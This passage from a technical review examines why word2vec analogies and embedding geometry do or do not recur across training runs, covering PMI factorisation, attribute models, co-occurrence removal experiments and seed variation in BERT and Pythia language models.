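- Weakly learned directions. The constant is small compared with coordinates that have grown a great deal during training. It may matter more in directions where the vectors have barely grown.
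- Different dot products. Balance selects one solution, up to rotation, from those that have the same dot products between words and contexts. Two runs can still arrive at different dot products, because they read the text in a different order or stop before they reach the best solution.

When word2vec processes a sampled word pair, it moves w by some multiple of u, and u by the same multiple of w. The main changes to WᵀW and UᵀU therefore still cancel in the difference WᵀW − UᵀU at every step, as they do for the full text.

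*Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models* (Karkada, Simon and colleagues, 2025) examines which dot products training reaches. Word2vec has too few dimensions to reproduce its ideal table of PMI values exactly, and nobody had established which approximation it learns. The paper solves a simplified version in which each word has a single vector that serves as both word and context vector. The loss then contains the dot products between the words themselves, so C can no longer stretch them. With a suitable weighting of word pairs, the corpus statistics determine the best solution up to rotation and reflection. When trained on 2 billion words of Wikipedia, the simplified model closely matched word2vec in how its learning progressed and in its test performance. This suggests that the text largely determines word2vec's geometry too, but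 doesn't prove it. For most other weightings, nobody knows the solution even for the simplified model.

### Penalising long vectors

A more explicit remedy is to add a penalty to the loss. Mu and colleagues use λ/2 times the sum of the squares of all the numbers in both tables, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. If a word number and a context number must multiply to 6, the sum of their squares is 37 for 1 and 6, 13 for 2 and 3, and about 12 for 2.45 and 2.45. The penalty therefore favours the same balanced solution that gradient descent approaches from small starting values. Mu and colleagues prove that, for any λ above zero and as long as both tables use all their dimensions, C can turn one best solution into another only if it is a rotation or a reflection.

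They tested the penalty with word2vec on 128 million words of Wikipedia and the 2013 analogy test, using the multiplication formula. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Numbers per vector | No penalty | λ = 10 | λ = 250 | λ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 56.42 | 56.52 | 56.45 | 53.97 |
| 300 | 67.68 | 67.72 | 69.09 | 65.93 |
| 500 | 69.09 | 69.20 | 70.35 | 65.54 |
| 1,000 | 66.22 | 66.31 | 68.20 | 61.81 |

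A moderate penalty raises accuracy by up to two points, with larger gains for longer vectors. Mu and colleagues conclude that the ambiguity does more harm in larger spaces. Their own figures make this doubtful, because λ = 10 in theory removes the ambiguity as completely as λ = 250 but never raises accuracy by more than 0.2 points. A weak penalty might need more training to take effect, however. The gain could equally well arise because a penalty discourages overfitting, which is a greater danger with longer vectors. They report one score per setting, so the experiment does not show whether the penalty makes answers more stable from run to run.

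Whether a penalty makes the cosines well defined depends on its form. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (2024) examines recommender systems, in which users and products take the place of words and contexts. One common penalty depends only on the product of the two tables, so it leaves the scale of each coordinate, and therefore the cosines, arbitrary. Another penalises the tables separately, which fixes the scales. In response, *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) attributes the problem to the training objective rather than to cosines, and proves that keeping every vector at length 1 during training also fixes the scales. Scaling vectors to length 1 after training, as many analogy programs do, does not help, because any stretching of the coordinates has already changed the angles.

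### Sampling embeddings to measure uncertainty

Even with a penalty, training returns a single table and doesn't show how firmly the text supports it. In *Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings*, Yrjänäinen, Boström and colleagues (2025) instead draw many tables at random. A table is more likely to be drawn the better it fits the text and a prior assumption that vectors are short. If the cosine between two words' vectors is similar in all the draws, the text determines it well.

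The prior has much the same effect as Mu's penalty, but it still leaves the rotation undetermined. Although rotations don't change cosines, they make it useless to average the vectors across draws. Every table is as probable as the same table with all its signs reversed, so the average of all possible draws is zero.

Yrjänäinen and colleagues remove this freedom by fixing as many context vectors as the embedding has dimensions. If C⁻ᵀ leaves that many independent vectors unchanged, it must be the identity matrix, and so must C. They prove that the restricted model can fit any text as well as the unrestricted one. In practice, they first train an embedding in the usual way and then hold its last few context vectors at their trained values. Fixing the vectors of other words instead made no difference to their results.

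Fixing the context vectors also fixes how the space is stretched. If they had been fixed at stretched values, the word vectors could have fitted the text equally well with different cosines. The spread of a cosine over the draws therefore measures the uncertainty from limited text, given one choice of stretching. Taking the context vectors from an embedding trained with the short-vector prior is sensible because that embedding should be balanced.

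Their main sampling method alternates between the two tables. It first holds the context vectors fixed, which makes finding a word's vector an ordinary logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, and lets the program draw each word's vector independently. It then holds the word vectors fixed and draws the context vectors. On artificial data with known true vectors, the method's 90% intervals for co-occurrence probabilities contained the true value 89% to 90% of the time. The intervals from a faster approximation used by earlier researchers contained it only 80% to 85% of the time on the largest datasets, so the approximation understated the uncertainty in the embeddings.

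On speeches from the US Congress, the average of the draws predicted unseen word pairs better than a single best-fitting table when there was little text. With 100,000 training pairs and 50 dimensions, the average gave the correct outcome a typical probability of 0.47, compared with 0.41 for the single table. With 5 million pairs, both reached about 0.52. These results are modest, because half the pairs were real and half were noise, so a model that always answered 50% would have scored 0.50. Both methods scored below that with 100,000 pairs, where averaging only reduced the damage from overfitting.

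The method is also slow. With 603 films, 100 dimensions and a million observations, it produced one draw about every 37 seconds, so 1,000 draws would take more than ten hours. Yrjänäinen and colleagues did not test analogies, but the draws would make such a test easy. The share of tables in which "queen" ranks above "prince" would show how strongly the text supports "queen" as the answer.

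## Why some analogies return: evidence from word co-occurrence

Training can stretch the space in different ways, but the text determines the ideal dot products between words and contexts. Runs on the same corpus therefore have the same target table of dot products, which depends only on how often words occur together. If that table already contains the parallelograms behind analogies, that is a reason to expect them to return after retraining.

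### The target that all runs share

Skip-gram with negative sampling is trained to distinguish real neighbours from noise words. Suppose a word and a neighbour occur together 100 times in a corpus, where chance would predict 10. With k = 5 noise words for each real pair, training also presents this pair as noise about 50 times. The pair is real in 100 of about 150 cases, so the best estimate of the probability that it is real is 2/3. The model estimates this probability as σ(w · u), which equals 2/3 when the dot product is log(100/50) = 0.69.

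The same reasoning applies to every pair, as Levy and Goldberg showed in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization* (2014). The ideal dot product is

w · u = PMI(w, u) − log k

In the example, the PMI is log 10 = 2.30 and log k is 1.61, so their difference is again 0.69. Skip-gram thus factorises a table of PMI values by fitting word vectors and context vectors whose dot products reproduce the table. Subtracting one word's row from another's cancels the term log k, because it is the same in every cell. Word2vec raises noise frequencies to the power 3/4, which alters the target slightly, but in the same way for every run.

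No run reaches this target exactly. Most pairs of words never occur together, so their PMI is minus infinity. The vectors also have too few dimensions to reproduce the whole table. Training can therefore only approximate it, and the fit is closest for frequent pairs because they appear most often in training. Levy and Goldberg trained skip-gram on 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and compared the training objective with its theoretical optimum. With k = 5, the objective was 39% away from the optimum at 100 dimensions, 36% at 500 and 7% at 1,000.

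The form of this compromise affects which analogies appear. The uncompressed PMI table, with negative values set to zero, came within 0.0001% of the optimum but trailed skip-gram on grammatical analogies, as it did in the later comparison by Levy, Goldberg and Dagan. Levy and Goldberg suspect that skip-gram does better because it gives more weight to frequent pairs, and grammatical analogies depend on common words such as "many" and "had".

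### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, offer an explanation of why PMI tables contain parallelograms. In their model, a word is a list of d yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or common and male or female, and each attribute affects the word's company independently of the others. Let M(i, j) be the number of times more often than chance that words i and j occur together, so that PMI is log M. The model assumes that

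M(i, j) = m₁(i, j) × m₂(i, j) × … × m_d(i, j)

with one factor per attribute. In the simplest version, an attribute of strength s contributes a factor of 1 + s if the two words agree on it and 1 − s if they differ.

Suppose royalty has a strength of 0.6 and gender a strength of 0.2. "King" and "queen" agree on royalty and differ in gender, so M is 1.6 × 0.8 = 1.28. "King" and "man" differ in royalty and agree on gender, so M is 0.4 × 1.2 = 0.48. The table shows M for each of the four words with each of the same four as context, and the differences between the logarithms of M.

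| Context | king | man | log king − log man | queen | woman | log queen − log woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| king | 1.92 | 0.48 | 1.39 | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.39 |
| queen | 1.28 | 0.32 | 1.39 | 1.92 | 0.48 | 1.39 |
| man | 0.48 | 1.92 | −1.39 | 0.32 | 1.28 | −1.39 |
| woman | 0.32 | 1.28 | −1.39 | 0.48 | 1.92 | −1.39 |

The two columns of differences are identical, and the general proof is short. The logarithm turns the product into a sum with one term per attribute. "King" and "man" differ only in royalty, so all the other terms cancel, and for any context c

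PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) = log m(royal, c) − log m(common, c)

where m is the factor for royalty. The right-hand side does not depend on gender, so "queen" and "woman" give the same result. The rows of the PMI table therefore satisfy king − man = queen − woman exactly. Without the logarithm they do not. In the first line of the table, king − man would be 1.44 and queen − woman 0.96.

A word embedding has to compress these rows, and one way is to keep only the table's leading eigenvectors. Each eigenvector is a pattern of values across the vocabulary, and the size of its eigenvalue measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. In the attribute model, d + 1 eigenvectors reproduce the whole PMI table however many words there are. A word's value in each eigenvector depends additively on its attributes, so compression preserves the parallelogram.

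Stronger attributes have larger eigenvalues and appear first. In the paper's four-word example, royalty is the stronger attribute. With only the first two eigenvectors, one constant and one representing royalty, "king" and "queen" have the same vector, as do "man" and "woman". Adding the third eigenvector separates the genders and gives the analogy question a single answer.

Korchinski and colleagues compared this with a table of Wikipedia counts for 10,000 words. As they kept more eigenvectors of the PMI table, accuracy on the 2013 test rose and then levelled off. Using M without the logarithm gave lower accuracy. In simulations with eight attributes, the PMI table gave 100% accuracy with eight or more dimensions, whatever the strengths of the attributes. With M, accuracy fell again as more dimensions were added when the strengths varied widely, because later eigenvectors encode combinations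 such as "royal and female", which distort the parallelograms.

### Why noisy counts can still give clear relations

Real counts contain random error, especially for rare pairs. To study its effect, Korchinski and colleagues add an independent error with standard deviation σ to each cell of the PMI table. An attribute's eigenvalue grows in proportion to the number of words in the vocabulary, m, while the largest eigenvalue of the error matrix is only about 2σ√m.

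For example, suppose two words occur together 10% more often than chance if they agree on an attribute and 10% less often if they differ. The attribute's eigenvalue is then about 0.1 × m. If σ is 1, a typical value of M is wrong by a factor of 2.7.

| Words | Eigenvalue of the attribute | Largest eigenvalue of the noise |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6 | 16 |
| 4,096 | 410 | 128 |

No single cell of the co-occurrence matrix is reliable evidence of the attribute, whether the matrix covers 64 words or 4,096. Noise hides the attribute at 64 words, but it is clearly detectable at 4,096 because its small effect is in the same direction across millions of cells.

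In simulations, accuracy stayed very high with σ around 1 and a moderate number of dimensions. Adding more dimensions eventually brings in eigenvectors that are mostly noise, and accuracy breaks down at roughly √m/σ dimensions, or about 640 for m = 4,096 words and σ = 0.1. The relations also survived when Korchinski and colleagues deleted 85% of the words at random, which matters because no real language has a word for every combination of attributes.

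Real text fits the model only loosely. Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that it does not handle ambiguous words such as "bank" or hierarchical attributes. Real parallelograms are also far from exact. Fournier and Dunbar (2021) point out in *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* that earlier measurements found offsets of the same relation tend to be closer to perpendicular than to parallel, though more aligned than offsets between unmatched words. The model is therefore better evidence for why some shared direction exists than for how precisely an embedding will reproduce it.

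### Removing the word pairs from the text

If relations depend on patterns across the whole vocabulary, an embedding should not need sentences that mention both "Lisbon" and "Portugal" to learn how capitals relate to countries. Chiang, Camacho-Collados and Pardos (2020), in *Understanding the Source of Semantic Regularities in Word Embeddings*, tested this with 3 billion words of web text. They set aside a fifth of the text as a source of replacement sentences and trained the CBOW version of word2vec on the rest.

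For each relation, they removed every sentence that contained both words of a pair and trained a new embedding. To keep the words as frequent as before, they also tried replacing each removed sentence with two others, each containing one of the two words. In a stricter version, they removed or replaced every sentence with any two words from the relation's vocabulary, such as "Lisbon" and "France". They tested the semantic categories of the 2013 test and those of BATS, a broader test with 50 word pairs per relation. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

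| Relation | Full text | Pairs replaced | Strict removal | Strict replacement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 test, average | 51.9 | 43.9 | 41.2 | 42.7 |
| BATS, average | 18.3 | 16.4 | 13.3 | 16.0 |
| Nationality adjectives | 86.4 | 81.7 | 81.3 | 83.1 |
| Family | 91.1 | 82.0 | 69.8 | 72.9 |
| All world capitals | 49.4 | 32.7 | 30.1 | 33.6 |
| Names and occupations | 45.1 | 42.1 | 12.0 | 34.9 |
| Opposites such as before and after | 27.6 | 27.6 | 28.6 | 35.1 |

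Even after the strict replacement, the embeddings kept about four fifths of their accuracy on the 2013 test and seven eighths on BATS. The result for names and occupations suggests that contexts where the two words appear separately matter more than those where they appear together. Strict removal cut accuracy from 45.1% to 12.0%, but it also deleted much of the corpus's text about people such as Plato. Adding replacement sentences, which never mention Plato together with "philosopher", raised accuracy to 34.9%.

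Replacing 79,000 sentences, less than 0.1% of the training text, reduced accuracy on world capitals by a third. That is more than a marginal loss, which is how Chiang and colleagues describe the overall effect. Many of the wrong answers were close to correct. For "Australia is to Canberra as Spain is to what?", the altered embedding ranked Barcelona and Valencia first and second, and Madrid fifth. It still captured the general relation between countries and their cities but had lost the information that identifies the capital.

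A difference of a point or two could also be due to chance, since Chiang and colleagues trained 184 embeddings on 156 corpora and so rarely or never repeated a run under identical conditions. The larger losses are well beyond the variation Rettenmeier found between English runs.

The attribute model explains why analogies can survive the removal of their word pairs. With 4,096 words, removing every pair that differs only in gender changes one cell in each row, or 4,096 of the table's 16.8 million cells. The other cells still reflect gender, so the gender eigenvector barely changes. Korchinski and colleagues set the corresponding cells of their Wikipedia table to zero and found that accuracy hardly fell. The model does less well with world capitals, probably because many of them are rare and the rest of their rows contain little information. However, Chiang and colleagues found only a weak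 correlation (−0.13) between word frequency and the loss in rank for capitals.

### Months in a circle

The attribute model covers yes-or-no properties, but some relations follow a continuous scale, such as the time of year. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often two months occur together, relative to chance, depends almost entirely on the interval between them. March and May, for example, occur together about as often, relative to chance, as September and November. Mathematicians call this translation symmetry, because moving both months by the same amount leaves the result nearly unchanged.

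When each row of a table is the row above shifted by one place, with the last entry wrapping round to the front, this symmetry makes the eigenvectors sine and cosine waves. For the 12 months, the slowest pair of waves completes one cycle per year and usually has the largest eigenvalue. Using one wave as the horizontal coordinate and the other as the vertical places the months around a circle, 30 degrees apart. Karkada and colleagues found such circles in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in large language models.

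They then deleted all co-occurrences between months from a Wikipedia table of 25,000 words, leaving out May, which is also a verb. In embeddings with 1,000 dimensions, the months still formed a circle in the right order. The missing information came from other seasonal words. For example, "ski" occurs more with "December" than with "August", and the reverse is true of "beach". A handful of highly seasonal words was enough to recover the order, but the words "one" to "seventeen" were not enough.

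The proof resembles the one for attributes. The eigenvalues of the seasonal waves, and the gaps between them, grow in proportion to the number of seasonal words, but deleting the co-occurrences between months affects at most 144 cells, however large the vocabulary is. The embedding must have fewer dimensions than words, because one with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the deletions instead of filling them in from the pattern in the rest of the table.

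A relation can be robust without being an analogy relation, however. On a perfect circle, the step from January to February points in the opposite direction from the step from July to August. With January at (1, 0), February at (0.87, 0.5) and July at (−1, 0), the vector-offset method gives

February − January + July = (−1.13, 0.5)

Apart from the three months in the question, the closest is June, with a cosine of 0.99, while August has only 0.59. Real embeddings have more dimensions and might give a different result, but the example shows that a failed analogy test does not prove that the relation is missing or unstable.

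### The paraphrase account

A rival explanation starts from pairs of words rather than attributes. According to Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, "man is to king as woman is to queen" means that the pair {man, queen} paraphrases the pair {king, woman}. Two pairs paraphrase each other if the words found near both members of the first pair are distributed like those found near both members of the second. For any context word c, they prove that

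PMI(queen, c) = PMI(king, c) − PMI(man, c) + PMI(woman, c) + paraphrase error + dependence error

The paraphrase error is log[p(c | queen, man) / p(c | king, woman)], which is zero if the paraphrase is perfect. The dependence error reflects how much more or less often the two words in each pair occur together than they would if they were independent, and it largely cancels if the two pairs are similar in this respect.

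The equation holds for any four words whose probabilities are above zero, whether or not they form an analogy. It explains real analogies only if the errors are small in practice. To test this, Fournier and Dunbar trained word2vec on 100 million characters of Wikipedia with a context window of five words. Only 16% of the pairs that the account depends on, such as "king" and "woman", occurred in the same window, so the error was undefined for the rest. The embedding still solved analogies about as well as expected.

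For pairs that did occur together, Fournier and Dunbar measured the distance to every pair that the 10,000 most frequent words can form, about 100 million in all. In 29 of 30 relations, the pair that completes the analogy had an average rank in the millions. If small paraphrase errors explained why analogies succeed, that pair should be among the closest, as {man, queen} should be to {king, woman}.

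A rank of 8 million out of 100 million is still better than chance, so the right pairs do resemble each other somewhat. Counts of three words in one window are also very sparse in such a small corpus, so the measured distances may partly reflect which counts happen to be zero. Allen and Hospedales assume a corpus large enough to avoid this. The test therefore does not refute their mathematics, but it makes paraphrase an unlikely explanation of how word2vec finds analogies in a corpus of this size. The attribute model needs only counts of two words at a time, and word2vec learns only from those counts. The model may also explain why the paraphrases hold approximately, since {king, woman} and {man, queen} each contain one royal and one common word, and one male and one female word.

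### Which relations should return

These results suggest that a relation should return after retraining if it affects the co-occurrences of many words, so that its eigenvalue is far above both the noise and the smallest eigenvalue the embedding can retain. A weak relation may not return, for reasons that depend on what changes between runs.

One reason is the limit on dimensions. Suppose an embedding has 300 dimensions, and the 300th and 301st patterns have eigenvalues of 50.2 and 49.9. Keeping either one, or a blend of the two, fits the counts almost equally well, so different seeds could lead to different choices. A slight change in the counts could also reverse their order. Near-ties among the leading eigenvalues don't cause this problem, because the embedding keeps both patterns, and mixing them is nearly the same as a rotation.

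The length of training may also limit which analogies return. Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, argue that language models learn the strongest patterns first. If word2vec does too, a short training run could leave the parts of the word vectors that encode weak patterns close to their random starting values.

Sampling noise matters mainly when the text changes. Two runs on the same corpus have the same counts, including any accidents in them. If one long court case creates a strong association between two words, a new seed should reproduce it, and only a new sample of documents would reveal that it was an accident. The predictions therefore differ:

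| Relation | New seed, same text | New sample of text |
|---|---|---|
| Strong and shared by many words | returns | returns |
| Near the dimension limit | may change | may change |
| Strong only through an accident of the corpus | returns | may disappear |

Theoretical support for the first row comes from Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*. They solve the training of a small network without word embeddings, in which inputs and targets depend on two yes-or-no concepts such as shape and colour. The question is whether the direction from circle to square is the same for red objects as for blue ones. At the end of training, the cosine between the two directions is

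(1 − √(νₓ · νᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓ · νᵧ))

Here νₓ is the strength of the combined shape-and-colour pattern in the inputs, divided by the strength of the pattern for shape alone, and νᵧ is the same ratio for the targets. If both are 0.25, the cosine is 0.6. The starting values do not appear in the formula, so every run ends with the same degree of parallelism as long as neither pattern starts at exactly zero. But the scale of the starting values affects how parallel the directions become during training, which could matter for embeddings whose training stops early. The proof assumes that the network's output layer is always at its optimum, which is not true in word2vec's training.

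No published study appears to have tested the prediction on retrained word embeddings, so it remains an inference. Korchinski and colleagues repeated their simulations with different attribute strengths and noise but did not retrain an embedding on the same text with new seeds. Pierrejean and Tanguy found that nationality adjectives and family nouns have stable neighbours, and the loss for nationality adjectives was small in Chiang's experiment. Both results fit the prediction, but neither study measured the eigenvalues behind these relations.

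A researcher could test this directly by training 20 or more embeddings on one corpus and another 20 on bootstrapped copies. Before training, they could use the PMI table alone to estimate how strong each relation is and how many dimensions it needs. They could then compare these estimates with how parallel the relation's offsets are in each run and how many answers change. They would have to allow for near-ties, because a relation can reappear in another run even if one answer changes, for example from Madrid to Barcelona. The prediction would be wrong if strong relations varied as much between seeds as those near the dimension limit.

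## Language models trained from different seeds

Language models also begin with an embedding table, which they use to look up a vector for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the text. A stack of layers then adjusts these input embeddings to their context, so "bank" has different vectors beside "river" and "loan". A new seed can change the input embeddings, the adjusted vectors (called hidden states) or the model's predictions. Researchers have compared all three across seeds, but rarely with analogies.

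### Fifteen BERT models

BERT is a language model that learns by predicting hidden tokens. In *Entropy, Disagreement, and the Limits of Foundation Models in Genomics*, Rochkoulets, Vrček and Šikić (2026) trained five copies on English Wikipedia and ten on plant DNA. Five of the DNA models used six-letter strings as tokens, and the other five used a tokeniser that merges frequent strings, as the English models did. All fifteen had 90 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, and were trained for five passes over about a billion tokens. Within each group of five, the models were trained on the same data in the same order but started from different random weights.

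The table compares the input embeddings, averaged over pairs of models in the same group:

| | English | DNA, merged strings | DNA, six-letter strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement on the closest neighbour | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| Overlap of the top 10 | 0.54 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Overlap of the top 100 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Rank correlation of the top 10 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Mean cosine after alignment | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.59 |

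The overlap measure here is stricter than the one in the word2vec studies. It divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct tokens across both lists. Two lists of ten that share seven tokens contain thirteen distinct tokens, so their overlap is 7/13, or 0.54. The English models therefore shared about seven of ten neighbours, and the DNA models shared between five and six.

Seven out of ten shared nearest neighbors is more than Wendlandt's team found for many words in word2vec, but the two results are not directly comparable, because a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens has fewer candidates for each place than one of tens of thousands of words.

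The English neighbours make sense. In one model, the closest tokens to "France" were "Spain", "Italy", "Paris", "Germany" and "French", and those closest to "football" included "baseball", "hockey" and "occer", a piece of "soccer". Agreement between the English models falls from 0.75 for the closest neighbour to 0.54 for the top ten. This would happen if the first neighbour were usually much closer than the rest and the later ones were nearly tied. Agreement doesn't drop this way in the DNA models, so their tokens may seldom have a clear closest neighbour.

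### Procrustes alignment

The last row of the table compares the vectors themselves, which is possible only after lining up the two spaces. Let the rows of X be the vectors from one run and the rows of Y the vectors for the same tokens from another. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖²

which is the sum of the squared distances between matching vectors. Since Q leaves all lengths unchanged, making this sum small is the same as making the dot products between matching vectors large. The solution comes from the singular value decomposition of XᵀY, which splits that matrix into a rotation U, a stretching Σ and a second rotation Vᵀ. Dropping the stretching leaves the best alignment, Q = UVᵀ.

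Suppose a second run rotates the vectors for "cat" and "dog" by 90 degrees and the vector for "car" by 120, with all vectors in a plane and of length 1. The best single rotation for aligning the two runs is about 100 degrees. It overshoots "cat" and "dog" by 10 degrees and undershoots "car" by 20, so the cosines after alignment are 0.985 for "cat" and "dog" and 0.94 for "car", with a mean of 0.97. All three words show an error, even though only "car" moved relative to the others. The mean cosine measures how far the two spaces differ overall, but the errors of single words don't reliably show which words moved.

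A rotation can partly align even unrelated vectors, because in 768 dimensions, the size BERT uses, it has 294,528 degrees of freedom and only 4,096 tokens to match. By a standard approximation for random matrices, two random tables of this size would reach a mean cosine of about 0.36. The English figure of 0.71 and the DNA figures of about 0.60 are well above that, and the gap between English and DNA is proportionally larger when measured from 0.36 than from zero.

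Rochkoulets and colleagues also report the squared difference that remains after alignment, which is 0.49 for English and 0.62 and 0.66 for DNA. These figures add little to the cosines, because with the usual scaling the squared difference is roughly one minus the square of the cosine. For English, that is 1 − 0.71², or 0.50.

### Entropy as an explanation

Their explanation is that DNA is much harder to predict. Entropy measures the uncertainty of a prediction in bits, and a blind guess among 4,096 tokens has 12 bits. The English models had less than 2 bits of uncertainty, equivalent to a choice among fewer than four equally likely tokens. The DNA models with merged strings had about 9 bits, equivalent to 512 tokens, and those with six-letter strings had more than 11, equivalent to over 2,000. If many tokens are plausible in every position, the data constrain the vectors only weakly, and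 two runs are less likely to produce the same ones.

This fits the co-occurrence account, in which noise and starting values can displace the weak patterns. But the experiment does not isolate entropy, because English and DNA also differ in other ways, including how unevenly their tokens are distributed. Comparing the two DNA groups provides a partial check. The six-letter models were clearly less certain than the merged-string models, but their top-10 overlap was slightly higher and their rank correlation was about the same. Only their closest neighbour and alignment were less stable.

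In *Context Staircase*, Yao, Hang and Xu (2026) trained small networks on addition, where the inputs fully determine the answer. Changing only the seed could still produce substantially different token embeddings, because the embeddings in different runs aligned with different wave patterns in the same statistics.

### What five seeds can miss

Five models make ten pairs, but the pairs are not independent, since each model appears in four of them. Five models are probably enough to estimate the average difference between English and DNA, because the gap is large and appears in nearly every measure. They are too few to estimate how often an unusual run occurs. If one seed in ten gave a markedly different embedding, a group of five would contain no such seed 59% of the time.

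Some seeds give unusual results. *The MultiBERTs* (2021) compared five BERT pretraining seeds on a measure of gender bias in how models interpret pronouns. Four had fairly similar scores, but the fifth differed by 0.20 from the seed chosen for comparison, when the average score was 0.45. With only the other four seeds, the measure would have seemed fairly stable.

The BERT experiment also held the order of the data constant, so it corresponds to retraining word2vec on a fixed corpus. It does not measure the effects of shuffling or bootstrapping the text. Rochkoulets and colleagues did not test analogies, and they averaged over the whole vocabulary, so their results do not show which tokens keep their neighbours.

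### When predictions converge

Predictions are easier to compare than embeddings, because rotating or stretching the internal vectors does not affect them as long as the rest of the model compensates. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, used five seeds at each of five sizes of Pythia, a family of openly released models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. At many points in training, they measured how far apart the seeds' predictions were with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

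KL(p, q) = Σ p(s) · log(p(s) / q(s))

where p(s) and q(s) are the probabilities that two models give to the next token s. It is zero only if the predictions are identical. They found four phases:

1. Up to about step 16, all models predict every token with nearly equal probability, so they hardly differ.
2. From step 16 to 256, the models learn how common each token is and ignore the context. Their predictions become much more alike.
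3. From step 256 to 2,000, they begin to use context, and the seeds move sharply apart.
4. After step 2,000, the larger models slowly become more alike again. The smallest end training about as far apart as they began.

The third phase is surprising because every model's predictions of real text keep improving. Suppose the next word is "queen". Early on, two models give it a probability of 0.0001, which reflects how rare the word is. Later, one gives it 0.5 and the other 0.05. Both predictions have improved greatly, but the KL divergence between the models (counting all other words as one outcome) has risen from 0 to 0.83.

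Agreement also depends on the word. The models converged most on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the" and "of". They differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives, and they finished further apart than they started on infrequent tokens. Analogy tests consist almost entirely of nouns, verbs and adjectives, and include some rare names of capitals and currencies. This is a reason to expect less agreement on analogies than the overall figures suggest, but the evidence is indirect because Fehlauer and colleagues measured predictions on 4,662 tokens of running English text. The pattern was similar when the models chose between a grammatical and an ungrammatical sentence, and the later phases also appeared in the MultiBERTs.

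Changing the seed seems to affect a model's internals about as much as some deliberate changes do. Language models use attention to draw on other tokens in a text, and *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how much attention each token receives in different models. Agreement averaged 0.82 between Pythia models that differed only in their seed, 0.89 between models of different sizes from one family, and 0.76 between models with different makers, data and tokenisers. The seed pairs were scored on longer texts, so the first figure isn't strictly comparable with the others.

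### Shared geometry across model families

Many recent studies report that different models arrive at similar geometry, so separate runs of one model might do so too. However, these studies compare different things.

Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, compared ten models with different architectures, from 70 million to 7 billion parameters. For each model, Picozzi calculated the distance between its predictions after every pair of contexts. The Fisher–Rao distance between two sets of probabilities is

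d(p, q) = 2 · arccos(Σ √(p(s) · q(s)))

For instance, "she poured a cup of" and "he ordered a mug of" should lead to similar predictions, and "the capital of France is" to very different ones. The comparison between models uses only the ranking of the distances between predictions, so the models need not share a vocabulary. The mean rank correlation was 0.88 for these distances and 0.62 for distances between hidden states in the middle layers.

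Stretching probably explains part of that gap. It changes the distances between hidden states but, as in word2vec, need not change the predictions. When Picozzi deliberately stretched the hidden states, agreement between them fell steadily, while agreement between predictions stayed the same.

Models with the same tokeniser ranked distances similarly, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.83, but often gave quite different probabilities in the same context. The median difference between two models' predictions was between 0.30 and 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1.41.

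Token embeddings are closer to word2vec vectors. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025) measured the cosines between 20,000 tokens in one model and correlated them with the cosines between the same tokens in another model from the same family. Correlations were high among the GPT-2 models and for the output embeddings of Llama 3, the table that turns the final hidden state into a prediction. They were low among the Gemma 2 models and for the input embeddings of the larger Llama 3 models, which use separate tables for input and output. Two models can therefore have similar output embeddings but dissimilar input embeddings, so anyone claiming that their embeddings agree has to specify which table they mean.

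Lee and colleagues also described each token as a weighted sum of its ten nearest neighbours and found that most tokens had similar weights across models. Some of the others had no similarity at all, probably because they hardly occur in the training text and have kept their random starting values.

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces vec2vec, a method for translating between the spaces of models that represent a whole passage as one vector. Unlike Procrustes alignment, vec2vec doesn't need matching pairs of vectors. It trains translators in both directions to produce vectors that are hard to tell from real ones, to return a vector to its starting point after a round trip, and to preserve the distances between passages.

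With one million passages for each model and no passages in common, the best translations identified the right vector among 8,192 candidates every time. Accuracy was worse on medical records, a kind of text absent from the translators' training data, and ranged from 1% to 100% depending on the pair of models. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several starts. Because the translator is a neural network that can map straight lines to curves, its success does not show that straight, parallel offsets in one space are straight and parallel in the other.

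Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, come closer to studying analogies because they compare vector differences. They put about 1,000 words into a neutral prompt and into prompts about topics such as feelings or typical situations, and recorded how far and in which direction each word's vector moved. Similarities between these movements in one model helped predict the movements of unseen words in another. But each difference is between two vectors of the same word, not between the vectors of two different words such as "man" and "woman".

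Models may be similar partly because their training text overlaps. *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026) gives this as one possible reason for the nearly identical cosines it reports among 21 emotion concepts in five models from different families. This explanation would fit the co-occurrence account, but if it is right, agreement between families is not independent confirmation from different data.

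### Why shared distances do not settle analogy answers

The cosine similarities between tokens can be highly correlated across two runs even when many analogy answers change. Among 20,000 tokens, there are about 200 million pairs, each with its own cosine. If the vectors have length 1, the choice between "queen" and "princess" to complete "man is to king as woman is to" depends on only six of those cosines, three for each candidate, and all six could change without visibly affecting the correlation.

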